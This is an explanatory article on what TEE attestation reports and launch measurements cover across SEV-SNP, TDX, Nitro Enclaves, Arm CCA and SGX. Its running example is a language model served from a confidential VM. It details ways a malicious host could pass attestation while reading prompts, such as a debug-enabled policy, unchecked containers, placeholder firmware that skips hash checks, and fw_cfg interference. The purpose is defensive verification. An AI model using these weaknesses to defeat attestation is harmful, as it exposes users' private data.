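# What launch measurements in TEE attestation reports omit

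## Attestation reports, launch measurements and confidential VMs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change its memory. A confidential VM is a complete virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Cloud customers use confidential VMs to run software on hardware they don't own. Because customers cannot inspect that hardware, the processor signs an attestation report on request, which is a short statement about the virtual machine. The report includes the launch measurement, which is a hash of the virtual machine's memory contents at startup.

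The launch measurement on SEV-SNP is 48 bytes long. Anyone who relies on a service in a confidential VM has to either trace the rest of its software back to that measurement or trust it without verification.

### Host, guest and verifier

In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read and write all of their memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP* that it also controls the tables that map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, injects interrupts, pauses and snapshots machines, and runs the devices they use. SEV-SNP leaves the hypervisor in charge of scheduling and devices but encrypts the virtual machine's memory and registers with a key the hypervisor never holds. Hardware checks detect when the hypervisor swaps, replays or remaps memory pages.

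The host is everything on the machine outside the confidential VM: the hypervisor, host kernel, emulated devices and the people who operate them. The guest is the software inside. Powell (2022) notes in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that the host may launch the guest from a maliciously altered image. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an altered image gets the same encrypted memory as an unaltered one. Attestation is meant for this case. In Powell's phrase, it "delays and delegates" the decision whether to trust a guest. The host can launch any image, the hardware records what was launched, and the guest's owner then decides whether to hand over any secrets.

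SEV-SNP offers less protection than some definitions of a TEE require. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the white paper for a service that runs AI models on private messages, starts from a general definition in which even people with physical access to the hardware cannot see the data. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP's threat model excludes invasive physical attacks on a running machine, side channels such as timing, bugs in the guest's own software, and availability, since the host can always switch the guest off.

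The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023. An attester produces evidence, a verifier (a party or program) checks it against reference values, which are the measurements it expects from known software, and a relying party acts on the result. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft profile for AMD's hardware, applies these terms to SEV-SNP. The report is evidence about the guest, and the attester is specialised hardware that runs only firmware signed by AMD, so the guest does not produce the evidence about itself. The verifier and the relying party can share a machine, as Birkholz and colleagues note. They do in WhatsApp's case, where the app on the user's phone checks the report before it sends anything.

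### A language model in a 64 GiB virtual machine

Suppose a company serves a language model from an SEV-SNP confidential VM with 64 GiB of memory and one GPU. A user wants to know that the operator cannot read her prompts.

The operator in this example controls the host and probably also wrote or assembled the guest. The host might try to read the user's prompts from the guest's memory, which the hardware is designed to prevent. The guest might also send the prompts to the operator, for instance by writing them to a log that the operator collects. The hardware doesn't prevent this, so the user's only defence is to know which software runs in the guest. Most of the difficulty in reading an attestation report comes from trying to establish that.

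Software in the guest starts in stages:

1. The firmware runs first. It prepares the virtual machine and starts a kernel.
2. The Linux kernel starts, with a command line of settings that can change its behaviour considerably.
3. The initrd, a small initial filesystem, runs its programs before Linux mounts the real root filesystem.
4. The root filesystem supplies the operating system proper, usually from a virtual disk that the host provides.
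5. Containers, which are packaged applications with their own files and settings, start on top of it.
6. The model server starts in one of the containers, loads the model's weights into the GPU's memory and begins to accept prompts.

The prompt is first readable at stage 6, but the earlier stages matter just as much because the kernel can read the memory of every program running on it and the initrd selects the guest's root filesystem. Birkholz and colleagues describe the remedy as a cascade in which each stage measures the next before starting it. Meta's service follows this pattern. Its initrd holds a SHA-256 hash and checks the root filesystem against it. The guest then checks a signed report from the GPU and shuts down if the check fails. An agent in the root filesystem verifies the containers.

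In a typical SEV-SNP launch that passes the kernel in directly, the launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel, initrd, command line and initial processor state, according to Asad and colleagues. It doesn't cover anything loaded later from disk or over the network, so it reaches stage 3 of the list at best, while the user's question is about stage 6.

### How the hardware builds the launch measurement

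AMD's published interface specification for SEV-SNP firmware gives the exact procedure. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the CPU die with its own firmware, carries it out. The host can send commands to this processor but cannot inspect its internals.

The host first issues a command to start the launch, and the secure processor sets a running digest to zero. The host then provides the initial contents of the guest's memory. For each 4 KB page, the secure processor hashes the contents, updates the running digest with the result, and encrypts the page with the guest's key. When the host has added all the pages, it issues a finishing command, and the guest can then run.

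The folding operation is called *extend*, and it turns up throughout attestation, well beyond AMD's launch digest. To extend a register is to replace its value with the hash of the old value joined to a new digest:

    D_new = H(D_old ‖ d)

Here H is the hash function, d is the digest of the new item, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. If a guest starts with two pages whose digests are a and b, the register goes from 0 to H(0 ‖ a) and then to H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b). Loading the pages in the other order gives a different result. Changing the first page also changes the final value, and no later extension can restore the original value, because that would require finding an input that produces a given hash. One fixed-length value can therefore represent a long sequence of items, although nobody can recover the items from it.

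SEV-SNP's version puts more into each step than the contents. The secure processor computes

    DIGEST_NEW = SHA-384(PAGE_INFO)

where PAGE_INFO is a small structure that holds the current digest, the SHA-384 hash of the page's contents, the page's type, its access permissions and its address in the guest. The same code at a different address gives a different measurement.

The page type matters because the digest omits the contents of some types. For an ordinary page, the secure processor hashes all 4 KB. For a page that the host declares "unmeasured", it enters a zero in place of the contents hash, so the digest covers only the page's type and address. A host cannot hide altered firmware by relabelling its pages as unmeasured, because relabelling also changes the digest. But a verifier who computes the expected digest has to know what the guest does with each unmeasured page.

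For example, the launch measurement omits the contents of the CPUID page, in which the host tells the guest what features its processor has. Asad and colleagues describe this page as measured in one passage, but their account of page types says its contents are left out, and AMD's specification confirms the second account. The secure processor checks the values against a policy instead of hashing them, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation.

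The secure processor accepts new launch pages only while the guest is in its launch state. The finishing command moves the guest to its running state, so the measurement is final before the guest executes its first instruction.

The launch measurement covers a tiny share of the guest's memory. The 64 GiB guest has 16,777,216 pages of 4 KB, and a plausible firmware image of 4 MiB fills 1,024 of them, or one in 16,384. With another 100 MiB of kernel and initrd, the hash still covers less than 0.2 per cent of memory. The unhashed pages are not a weakness at launch, because the guest must explicitly accept a page before it can use it. But the measurement does not cover what the guest writes to them later.

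A verifier needs a reference value to compare the digest with. Asad and colleagues point to a public tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes one from the firmware, kernel, initrd, command line and number of virtual processors. The two values must match exactly, and even a timestamp that a compiler leaves in one binary changes the result. An outsider recomputing the value from source code therefore needs builds that reproduce byte for byte.

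### What a signature can show

The secure processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip and from the versions of its firmware. AMD certifies that key. A valid signature shows that genuine AMD hardware at a stated firmware version produced the report. This guarantee has failed in practice on an older generation of chips, codenamed Milan. Asad and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers extracted the root secret with software alone and could then forge reports.

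A genuine processor alone is little help to the user in the example. The operator can rent or buy one, boot its own prompt-logging image on it as a confidential VM, and get a valid signature. The measurement field would have a different value for the logging image than for the advertised one, but only if the images differ in something the measurement covers.

The report also has a 64-byte field called REPORT_DATA, which the guest fills in when it requests the report. This field usually serves to tie the report to a connection. The guest generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the field. The user's app then checks that the hash matches the key at the other end of its encrypted connection. A match shows that the connection ends inside the guest and not at a machine in between. If the app also sends a random number and the guest includes it, the app can check that the report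 is fresh. Under AMD's specification, the host can also request a report about a guest, but the firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeros, so the host cannot insert its own key that way.

The secure processor copies the 64 bytes of REPORT_DATA into the report without interpreting them, so dishonest guest code can put anything there. The user can trust a key hash in this field only if she has first used the launch measurement to recognise the code that produced it.

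The host supplies another field, the 32-byte HOST_DATA, with the finishing command, and the firmware does not interpret this field either. The signature shows that the host gave this value at launch. The verifier has to judge whether the value is acceptable, and the guest's code determines whether the guest uses it.

### The start of a program and its later state

Nothing the guest does after launch changes the launch measurement. If a guest that has been running for a month requests a new report, the report has a new signature and new REPORT_DATA but the same 48-byte measurement as on the first day.

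Suppose that on the third day somebody exploits a bug in the model server, then one in the kernel, and takes over the guest. The measurement still matches on the fourth day. The attacker can now request reports from inside the guest with a hash of their own key in REPORT_DATA, and the user's app will accept the connection. Asad and colleagues conclude more generally that attestation of the initial state establishes nothing about runtime state. Some platforms add runtime registers that guest software can extend after launch, but these record only what the guest's software logs as it loads things, not what a loaded program does.

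A second limit, which would hold even if memory never changed, is that a hash identifies software without assessing it. A backdoored image also has a stable measurement, and the hardware will report it accurately. A match with the reference value is therefore evidence that the software is trustworthy only if someone has examined the software behind that value.

### Four labels for a piece of state

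It helps to ask how a change to any file, setting or region of memory that could affect the prompts would show up in the signed report. There are four possible answers.

| Label | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | The hardware signs a value that includes its hash | The firmware |
| Bound | Measured code checks it against a hash or key that is itself measured or signed | A root filesystem whose hash sits in the measured initrd |
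| Recorded but chosen by the host | It appears in the signed report, with a value the host picked | HOST_DATA |
| Not covered | It can change without any signed value changing, and no measured code checks it | A container that the guest downloads and starts unchecked |

The label "bound" needs the closest look because it depends on code. The hardware hashes the initrd, but a program in the initrd must then perform the check correctly and stop the boot if it fails. If the program only prints a warning and continues, the root filesystem is not covered, even though its correct hash is in the measured initrd. The strength of the check also depends on whether it uses a hash or a key. A hash check accepts only one version of a file, while a signature check accepts any version the key holder signs, including those signed later. In the running example, the key holder may well be the operator.

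Designers can change which label applies to an item. For example, a configuration file on the host's disk is not covered, but the host can put the file's hash in HOST_DATA, and measured guest code can refuse any file that does not match. The file is then bound to a value that the host chose. A verifier can confirm the file's contents by comparing HOST_DATA with an expected hash. Without that comparison, the verifier learns only that the guest is using the file the operator chose.

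The labels apply to each component separately, and one weak component can undo the protection the others provide. In the example, the firmware, kernel and initrd could all be measured and the root filesystem bound, with every value matching its reference. But if the guest then fetches its containers by name from the operator's server and runs them without checking them, the operator can replace the model server with one that logs each prompt. The user's app would receive the same launch measurement as before.

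## Listing what each platform's report measures

A verifier needs to know what the hardware hashed to produce a launch measurement before comparing it with a reference value. The inputs differ between platforms. They also differ between clouds that use the same chip, because the host decides which parts of the guest to load before launch.

### SEV-SNP's six page types

The host starts an SEV-SNP launch with SNP_LAUNCH_START, adds memory with SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE and ends the launch with SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. Each update command includes a page type, and AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines six. The launch digest covers the page's type, address and permissions for all six types, but it covers the page's contents for only two.

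| Page type | What the page holds | Contents in the digest? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Data from the host, such as the guest's firmware | Yes |
| CPU state (VMSA) | The starting registers of one virtual processor | Yes, except two clock fields |
| Zero | Zeros | No |
| Unmeasured | Data from the host | No |
| Secrets | Keys for talking to the secure processor | No |
| CPUID | The host's list of processor features | No |

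The measurement can safely omit the contents of a zero page because the secure processor writes the zeros itself. The secrets page holds fresh random keys that the host cannot read, and hashing them would give every launch a different measurement. But the page also holds a 16-byte value that the host chooses, which AMD calls GOSVW. It indicates processor workarounds to the guest's operating system in a format that the host defines. Neither the digest nor any other field of the report includes it.

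On a guest that uses AMD's Secure TSC feature, neither the launch measurement nor the rest of the report includes the clock frequency that the host requests at launch. The secure processor uses that frequency to set the guest's clock scaling after it hashes the CPU-state page, and it treats the two clock fields as zero for the hash.

Some pages are empty working space. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists a block of memory that the host must prepare before the guest's firmware can start. Only the block's structure enters the digest. Omitting its contents is harmless if the firmware overwrites the block before reading it, but a verifier can confirm this only by examining the firmware.

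The host can add memory in pages of 4 KB or 2 MB. The page size doesn't affect the measurement, because the secure processor hashes a 2 MB page as 512 consecutive 4 KB pages.

### Counting pages in the 64 GiB guest

Suppose the 64 GiB guest that serves the language model has eight virtual processors and 4 MiB of firmware. The host adds 1,024 normal pages for the firmware, eight CPU-state pages, one secrets page and one CPUID page. That makes 1,034 steps in the digest, plus one for each page of working memory the firmware needs.

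Google names three inputs to the SEV-SNP launch digest on Google Cloud: the virtual firmware, the structure of the special pages, and one CPU-state page for each virtual processor. The kernel, initrd and command line are absent, so the digest covers only the first stage of the boot sequence. On a host that passes the kernel in directly, the digest can cover all three if the host places their hashes in a normal page. A verifier who knows only that a service runs on SEV-SNP therefore can't tell whether replacing the kernel would change the measurement.

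Google's confidential VMs record the kernel elsewhere, in a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the security chip found in many computers. Its registers cover the bootloader's commands and the files it reads. Google describes these measurements as attested by software, unlike the secure processor's. PCR 0, the register that normally covers the firmware, leaves out the firmware binary so that Google's routine firmware updates don't break customers' checks.

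### The effect of virtual processors on the digest

The SEV-SNP digest changes when the operator resizes the guest, even if all of its software stays the same. The cause is the CPU-state page. Write D_f for the digest after the firmware pages, V0 and V1 for the starting states of two virtual processors, and E(D, V) for the step that extends digest D with state V. Then

    one processor:    E(D_f, V0)
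    two processors:   E(E(D_f, V0), V1)

The second processor adds another hashing step, so the final value would change even if V0 and V1 held identical bytes. Google's hosts add the states one at a time, in order, which means a guest with eight processors has eight such steps.

The type of processor affects the measurement because the starting register values identify it. An x86 processor comes out of reset with its family, model and stepping numbers in the EDX register. QEMU, an open-source program that many hosts use to run virtual machines, writes the chosen CPU model's numbers into each starting state, so moving the guest to another generation of virtual processor changes the hash. The CPU-state page also has a field of feature switches, including the one for Secure TSC, and turning a feature on changes the measurement too.

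A service that runs on four machine sizes and two processor models therefore needs eight reference values for each build of its firmware. The verifier cannot tell from the digest alone whether an unfamiliar value comes from two extra processors or a modified firmware image. It has to compute the expected value for that exact configuration, and should reject the report if none of the permitted configurations matches. Extra memory causes less trouble because the additional pages are added after launch, so a guest with 128 GiB can have the same digest as one with 64 GiB.

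### How Intel builds MRTD

Intel TDX stores a guest's initial measurement in a register called MRTD. The TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs on the main processor in a protected mode, does the work that the secure processor does on AMD's chips. In a Linux kernel patch, Yamahata (2025) describes MRTD as a SHA-384 digest of the build process. The module hashes a record of the host's operations and includes page contents only when the host asks for them.

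The build goes as follows:

1. The host creates the guest, and the module initialises MRTD.
2. For each initial page, the host issues an add command. The module copies the page into the guest's encrypted memory and extends MRTD with the page's guest address.
3. If the contents are to count, the host also issues an extend command for each 256-byte chunk of the page. The module then hashes the chunk's address and its bytes.
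4. The host finalises the measurement, and the guest can run.

A 4 KB page has 16 chunks, so hashing the same 4 MiB of firmware takes 1,024 add commands and 16,384 extend commands. On Linux, host software chooses whether to measure a region's contents by setting a flag, which the Linux kernel's *Intel TDX* documentation calls KVM_TDX_MEASURE_MEMORY_REGION. Without the flag, the data is still copied into the guest's memory, but MRTD includes only the addresses.

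As with AMD's unmeasured pages, a host cannot use this option to hide altered firmware, because skipping the extend commands changes MRTD. The risk is in regions whose contents the reference value also excludes. One such region is the TD Hand-Off Block, in which the host describes the memory layout to the guest's firmware. Its contents vary with the machine, so the firmware hashes the block after starting and stores the result in a runtime register.

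TDX has four of these runtime registers, called RTMRs, and the hardware signs them together with MRTD. Google Cloud assigns them as follows:

| Register | Contents on Google Cloud |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The guest's virtual firmware |
| RTMR[0] | The firmware's configuration, including the Hand-Off Block, ACPI tables and Secure Boot settings |
| RTMR[1] | The bootloader |
| RTMR[2] | The kernel and its command line |
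| RTMR[3] | Whatever the user's own software adds |

ACPI tables are the host's descriptions of the virtual hardware. Secure Boot is the firmware's check of signatures on the software it starts.

MRTD alone covers about as much of the boot process as Google's SEV-SNP digest. A TDX verifier who also checks the runtime registers can verify the kernel too, but only if the firmware and bootloader each hash the next stage before starting it. If they don't, the hardware still signs whatever values the registers contain.

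Creating a virtual processor on TDX doesn't extend MRTD, so guests with different numbers of processors can have the same MRTD. The number can still affect RTMR[0], since the host's hardware descriptions include it. Neither register covers memory that the host adds to a running guest. Intel's (2025) base specification for the TDX module distinguishes this memory from pages added during the build. Pages added to a running guest stay pending until the guest accepts them, and MRTD is final by then.

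### Nitro Enclaves, Arm CCA and SGX

An AWS Nitro Enclave is a virtual machine with no persistent disk, split off from a customer's cloud machine, the parent instance. The customer packs a kernel, a command line and one or more initial filesystems into an image file. When Amazon's hypervisor starts the enclave, it computes SHA-384 hashes over that file and stores them in registers called PCRs. PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 the kernel, command line and boot filesystem, and PCR2 the application's filesystem. PCR3 holds a hash of the parent's access role, PCR4 a hash of the parent's instance ID, and PCR8 a hash of the certificate that signed the image, if there is one.

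A Nitro measurement usually covers more of the software stack than AMD's or Intel's launch measurement, because the image includes the application. But Amazon's hypervisor takes the measurements and Amazon's infrastructure signs them, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX treat the hypervisor as part of the untrusted host. A Nitro report can reassure a user about the company that rents the parent instance, but the user still has to trust Amazon.

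Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) calls a confidential VM a realm. Its Realm Initial Measurement starts with the realm's configuration parameters and is updated as the host loads the initial pages. For each page, the host sets a flag that determines whether the measurement covers the page's contents or only its address, much as on TDX. The measurement also includes the starting state of any virtual processor that is ready to run. After launch, software inside the realm chooses which hashes to add to four Realm Extensible Measurements.

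Intel's older SGX protects an enclave within a single process. Its measurement, MRENCLAVE, is a SHA-256 hash of the steps that built the enclave. The hash covers the enclave's size and each page's position and permissions, but it covers page contents only in the 256-byte chunks that the loader added to the measurement. The operating system stays outside the enclave, so MRENCLAVE doesn't cover the kernel, and the enclave's code has to treat the kernel as hostile. SGX has no runtime registers for code that the enclave loads later.

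### Settings signed beside the measurement

A launch measurement can match even when the guest's settings let the host read its memory. On SEV-SNP, the digest doesn't cover the guest policy, a set of switches that the host passes in at launch. One switch permits debugging, which lets the host decrypt the guest's memory with the SNP_DBG_DECRYPT command. The operator in the running example could boot the advertised image with debugging enabled, produce the right 48-byte measurement, and read each prompt.

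The SEV-SNP report includes the policy in a field separate from the measurement. A verifier can check that field, but one who compares only the measurement does not check the policy. On AMD's older SEV, the measurement covered the policy too. QEMU's *AMD Memory Encryption* gives that measurement as a keyed hash over the firmware version, the policy, the launch digest and a random number.

These are the main fields that the secure processor signs along with the measurement:

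| Field | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|
| Guest policy | The host passes it in; the guest's owner can require a particular value |
| Patch levels | The secure processor records them; the host can report a lower level than the one installed |
| Platform information | The secure processor, from the machine's configuration |
| HOST_DATA | The host, once, at launch |
| REPORT_DATA | The guest, each time it requests a report |
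| Privilege level | The guest, but no higher than that of the requesting code |
| Image identifiers and version | Whoever signs the optional identity block |
| Migration agent's ID | The host, by attaching an agent |

Other policy switches set requirements for the machine. They can forbid multithreading, in which two threads share a processor core and may leak information to each other. They can also require ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from seeing even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues explain that without it, a host can infer patterns in the guest's data by watching the ciphertext change. The secure processor refuses to launch a guest on a machine that doesn't meet the guest's policy, and the host cannot change the policy afterwards. *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, Edgeless Systems' documentation for Contrast, a product that runs containers in confidential VMs, gives one real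 configuration, which forbids debugging and migration agents, permits multithreading, and doesn't require ciphertext hiding.

The migration agent is a second confidential VM that the host can attach at launch to help move the guest between machines. When the agent exports a guest, it receives the guest's security context, including the key that protects memory pages swapped out to the host. The host already has those pages in encrypted form, so a host that controls the agent could read them. The agent also passes the launch digest to the secure processor on the new machine. AMD counts the agent as part of what the guest's owner must trust, and advises verifiers to check the agent's attestation report as well. The simplest defence is to accept only policies that forbid an agent.

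A verifier has to choose which patch level to check, because the host can update the secure processor's firmware while guests are running. The report gives the current level, the level at launch, the level the host chose to report, and the committed level, which is the minimum to which the host can roll back. Powell treats the current level as informational and tells verifiers to check whether the committed level fixes every vulnerability they care about. If it doesn't, the host can reinstall a vulnerable version even if the guest is currently running on patched firmware.

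Asad and colleagues note that a bit in the platform information shows whether AMD's startup check for memory aliasing has finished. Memory aliasing is a fault in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. AMD added the check in response to BadRAM, an attack that exploited this fault. The bit is also outside the launch measurement.

The secure processor can make some of these comparisons before the guest starts. The host may supply an identity block, signed by the guest's owner, with an expected digest and policy. If either differs from the actual value, the processor does not finish the launch. But the block is optional, and an operator can sign one with its own key, so the protection depends on the verifier recognising the hash of the signing key in the report.

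Edgeless Systems' Contrast uses the block without a signing key that could be stolen. It fixes the signature to a constant and computes a public key that makes the signature valid for the given block, so nobody has the matching private key. The public key's hash then depends only on the block's contents and changes whenever the expected digest or the policy does.

On TDX, the host sets the corresponding values in a 1,024-byte structure when it creates the guest, according to *Intel TDX Module ABI*, notes on the interface by the developer ksayid. The structure includes a 64-bit field of attributes, one of which permits debugging. The host also fills three 48-byte fields, MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG, which the module copies into the report without interpreting. The guest supplies 64 bytes of report data, as on SEV-SNP. A valid report can contain both a correct MRTD and the debug attribute,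 so checking for that attribute is as necessary on TDX as on SEV-SNP.

### Coverage by platform and layer

The table below applies the four labels to each platform as its vendor supplies it, except that rows naming Google describe Google Cloud's configuration. "Bound if checked" means the layer is bound if measured code enforces a check on it, and otherwise not covered. Entries for runtime registers assume that every earlier stage hashed the next.

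| Platform | First code (usually firmware) | Kernel | Command line | Disk | Host inputs | Later code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP, kernel passed in directly | Measured | Measured, as a hash that the firmware must check | Measured, as a hash that the firmware must check | Bound if checked | CPUID values: not covered. HOST_DATA: recorded but chosen by the host | Bound if checked |
| SEV-SNP on Google Cloud | Measured | Not covered by the hardware's report | Not covered by the hardware's report | Not covered | CPUID values: not covered. HOST_DATA: recorded but chosen by the host | Not covered |
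| TDX on Google Cloud | Measured (MRTD) | Measured (RTMR[2]) | Measured (RTMR[2]) | Bound if checked | ACPI tables: measured (RTMR[0]). MRCONFIGID: recorded but chosen by the host | Measured if guest software extends RTMR[3]; otherwise bound if checked |
| Nitro Enclaves | The kernel comes first | Measured (PCR0, PCR1) | Measured (PCR0, PCR1) | No persistent disk; the image's filesystems are measured (PCR0 to PCR2) | Parent's role and instance ID: recorded but chosen by the parent's operator | Bound if checked |
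| Arm CCA | Measured if the host includes its contents | Measured if loaded with its contents at launch, or extended later | Measured if loaded with its contents at launch, or extended later | Bound if checked | Personalisation value: recorded but chosen by the host | Measured if realm software extends a register; otherwise bound if checked |
| SGX | Measured (the enclave's program) | Outside the enclave; not covered | Not covered | Bound if checked | Not covered | Bound if checked |

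## Tying the kernel, initrd and command line to the measurement

On a QEMU host, the launch measurement can match its reference value even when the guest boots a kernel that the host swapped in. In their KVM Forum 2021 talk, *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, Murik and Franke traced this failure to the order of events at launch. The host names a kernel, an initrd and a command line when it starts QEMU, but QEMU doesn't copy them into the guest's initial memory. It offers them through fw_cfg, an emulated device from which the guest's firmware reads files and settings. The secure processor hashes the initial memory, which contains the firmware, before the guest starts. The firmware fetches the kernel from fw_cfg and jumps to it after the guest starts.

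In the running example, the operator could therefore supply a kernel that copies each prompt out of the model server's memory.

### Three hashes in a measured page

Murik and Franke's remedy is measured direct boot. It adds hashes of the three files to the guest's initial memory and leaves the files themselves outside. It needs support in both QEMU and OVMF, the open-source firmware that QEMU's virtual machines commonly use. The launch then goes as follows:

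1. QEMU reads the firmware image, which declares an area of guest memory reserved for hashes. QEMU's description of the firmware interface gives this area 1,024 bytes.
2. QEMU computes a SHA-256 hash of the kernel, the initrd and the command line, and writes the three hashes there.
3. The secure processor hashes the firmware and the page that contains the hash table.
4. The guest starts. The firmware fetches each file through fw_cfg, hashes it and compares the result with the table.
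5. If all three match, the firmware starts the kernel. If one doesn't, the firmware halts.

The 168-byte table has an 18-byte header and three 50-byte entries, each with an identifier, a length and a hash. In Murik and Franke's example, the initrd entry is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, so that guest had no initrd. Without this entry, if the host added an initrd, the firmware would have no hash to check it against.

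A host has three ways to attack this arrangement. It can supply a different kernel with that kernel's true hash, which changes the table and so the launch measurement. It can replace the firmware with a version that skips the comparison, which also changes the measurement. Or it can write the expected hashes into the table and then pass a different kernel through fw_cfg. The measurement is then correct, so the only defence is the firmware's refusal to boot a kernel that doesn't match its hash in the table.

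Hashing the files this way is also faster than loading them into initial memory. In a boot log from *Measured SEV boot with kernel/initrd/cmdline* (Murik, 2021), the kernel is 7,379,328 bytes and the initrd is 12,483,878 bytes. They would fill 4,850 pages of 4 KB, and the secure processor would have to hash each one. The table adds one page, so the 1,034 steps counted earlier for the 64 GiB guest become 1,035. The main processor hashes the files instead, after the guest starts. In an email exchange (The Mail Archive, 2025), the firmware developer Gerd Hoffmann says the design works this way because the secure processor is relatively slow at hashing.

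Measured direct boot protects the kernel, initrd and command line from changes but doesn't hide them. The host supplies all three and can read them, so a service's operator must not put passwords or keys in the initrd.

### Firmware that doesn't check the hashes

The hash table helps only if the firmware checks files against it. Murik's 2021 patches gave OVMF two versions of the checking routine. Ordinary builds got a placeholder that accepts every file, and only the AmdSevX64 build got the version that compares hashes. If an operator builds firmware that reserves the area for hashes but includes the placeholder, QEMU still fills in the correct hashes and the secure processor still measures them, but the firmware boots any kernel it is given. The measurement would still match the reference value a verifier computed from that firmware and the advertised kernel.

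If the firmware declares no area for the hash table, QEMU has nowhere to write the hashes. The patch series *SEV: fixes for -kernel launch with incompatible OVMF* made QEMU skip them and print a warning. The hosting company VPSBG reports that a launch with hashes switched on fails before the virtual machine starts if the firmware lacks the area. A warning on the host doesn't help a remote user. She has to rely on a reference value computed from firmware that she, or someone she trusts, knows will check the kernel, initrd and command line against the hashes.

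Feldman-Fitzthum (2024), in *AmdSev: Halt on failed blob allocation*, pointed out a flaw in the routine. A malicious host might interfere with fw_cfg so that a file fails to load, and the firmware would then move on to its next boot option. The launch measurement would stay the same because neither the firmware nor the hash table changes. His patch makes the firmware halt when a file fails to load. A verifier who still accepts the digest of an older build accepts firmware with this flaw.

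Current code also continues the boot if a file has no entry in the table, and leaves that file unmeasured, according to a comment in the source hosted by QEMU (2021). A host could therefore omit the initrd's entry and supply any initrd. Omitting the entry changes the measured page, so a verifier who expects all three entries will notice.

*analyzing CVE-2025-2296* (2025) describes a related flaw in Secure Boot, which checks signatures instead of hashes. QEMU versions before 10.0 edited a header in the kernel file before passing it on, which broke the kernel's signature. OVMF rejected the file, then fell back to an older loader that didn't check signatures. The post rates the impact as limited, partly because a guest has to trust its host anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to a confidential VM, and OVMF has not used the old loader in confidential VMs since its November 2025 release. The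 hash table still worked despite the flaw, because the firmware compares hashes when it fetches a file, before either loader runs.

### From SEV to SEV-SNP

The separate firmware build is older than the hash table. James Bottomley of IBM, posting as jejb (2020), created it to boot encrypted disks. It contained the GRUB bootloader and did little except start it and try to open an encrypted volume. Murik's patches let the same build accept a kernel from QEMU. The OVMF patches went into the main source tree in July 2021, and Murik and Franke expected the QEMU patches in version 6.2.

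Both halves targeted AMD's original SEV, on which attestation happens before the guest runs. The secure processor produces the measurement, the guest's owner approves it, and the host then injects the owner's secret, such as a disk key, into the guest. QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* gives the digest for this older technology:

    digest = SHA-256(firmware ‖ hash table ‖ processor states)

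SEV-SNP builds its digest page by page and lets the running guest request a report, so the code needed changes. Murik and Franke listed SEV-SNP support as future work in 2021. QEMU supported it by March 2025, according to Daniel Berrangé, another developer in the email exchange.

*SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) is an earlier, complete open-source version for SEV-SNP. It combines AMD's modified Linux, QEMU and OVMF with scripts that prepare an image, launch it and check its report. It divides the boot into two stages. The first contains the firmware, kernel, initrd and command line, which the hash table ties to the launch measurement. The second is the root filesystem, whose hash can be included in the measured command line.

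SNPGuard's design makes kernel updates awkward. The guest keeps running the first-stage kernel after it switches to the root filesystem, so installing a new kernel on the disk has no effect. The operator has to build a new first stage, which changes the launch measurement. Wilke and Scopelliti considered putting only a bootloader in the first stage. The launch measurement would then no longer depend on the kernel, but the bootloader would have to verify the kernel some other way.

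### Alternatives to the hash table

Berrangé called the hash table a niche feature. He argued that it is usually saner to let the guest choose its own kernel, and that a fixed hash suits the command line badly because many command lines are valid. Hoffmann described it as more experimental than something in production use. Both were thinking about general-purpose virtual machines, whose owners update kernels routinely. A service that runs one model server needs less freedom, and its users benefit when a changed kernel produces a different digest.

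Hoffmann and Berrangé preferred using Secure Boot with a unified kernel image (UKI), which combines the kernel, initrd and command line in one executable file. The guest can then accept a new kernel without a new reference value, but users have to trust whoever holds the signing key.

A UKI also works with the hash table, because OVMF can start any EFI program that QEMU passes in as a kernel. SNPGuard supports this, and VPSBG requires it for its measured boot. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a hosting provider's guide, warns that with separate files a malicious host could alter the initrd or command line without changing the kernel. That is true if only the kernel is hashed, but the hash table has entries for all three. Using a UKI here is therefore mostly a convenience, because the operator and verifier have only one file to publish and check.

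An IGVM file covers more of the guest's initial state. It lists what the host should load, at which addresses and with which page types, along with the processor's starting state. According to QEMU's documentation, the loading is deterministic, so whoever builds the file can compute the launch measurement at the same time. One file can describe the same guest for SEV, TDX and ordinary machines. QEMU's IGVM loader dates from July 2025, according to the change log at OpenBMC (2025).

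If the IGVM file contains the kernel, the secure processor can hash the kernel directly, so the firmware doesn't need to compare anything. However, this requires the slow hashing that the table avoids. The measurement also omits some items in the file. In the 2025 email exchange, Jörg Rödel explained that the digest covers the presence of an IGVM parameter but not its value, so the same guest has the same digest on differently configured hosts. A kernel hash passed as a parameter would therefore provide no protection, and has to be in a measured page instead. *edk2 goes igvm* (2026) shows how to wrap OVMF in such a file. The firmware then receives the guest's memory layout as a parameter instead of reading it from fw_cfg, but the host still chooses the value.

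Smaller firmware reduces the amount of hashing and the code to review. OVMF's 4 MiB fill 1,024 pages, whereas a 256 KB image would fill 64. Stage0, from Google's Project Oak, starts a Linux kernel and leaves out most of what OVMF offers, and WhatsApp's service uses a modified version of Stage0. Small firmware still has to check the kernel somehow, so its size alone doesn't extend what the measurement covers.

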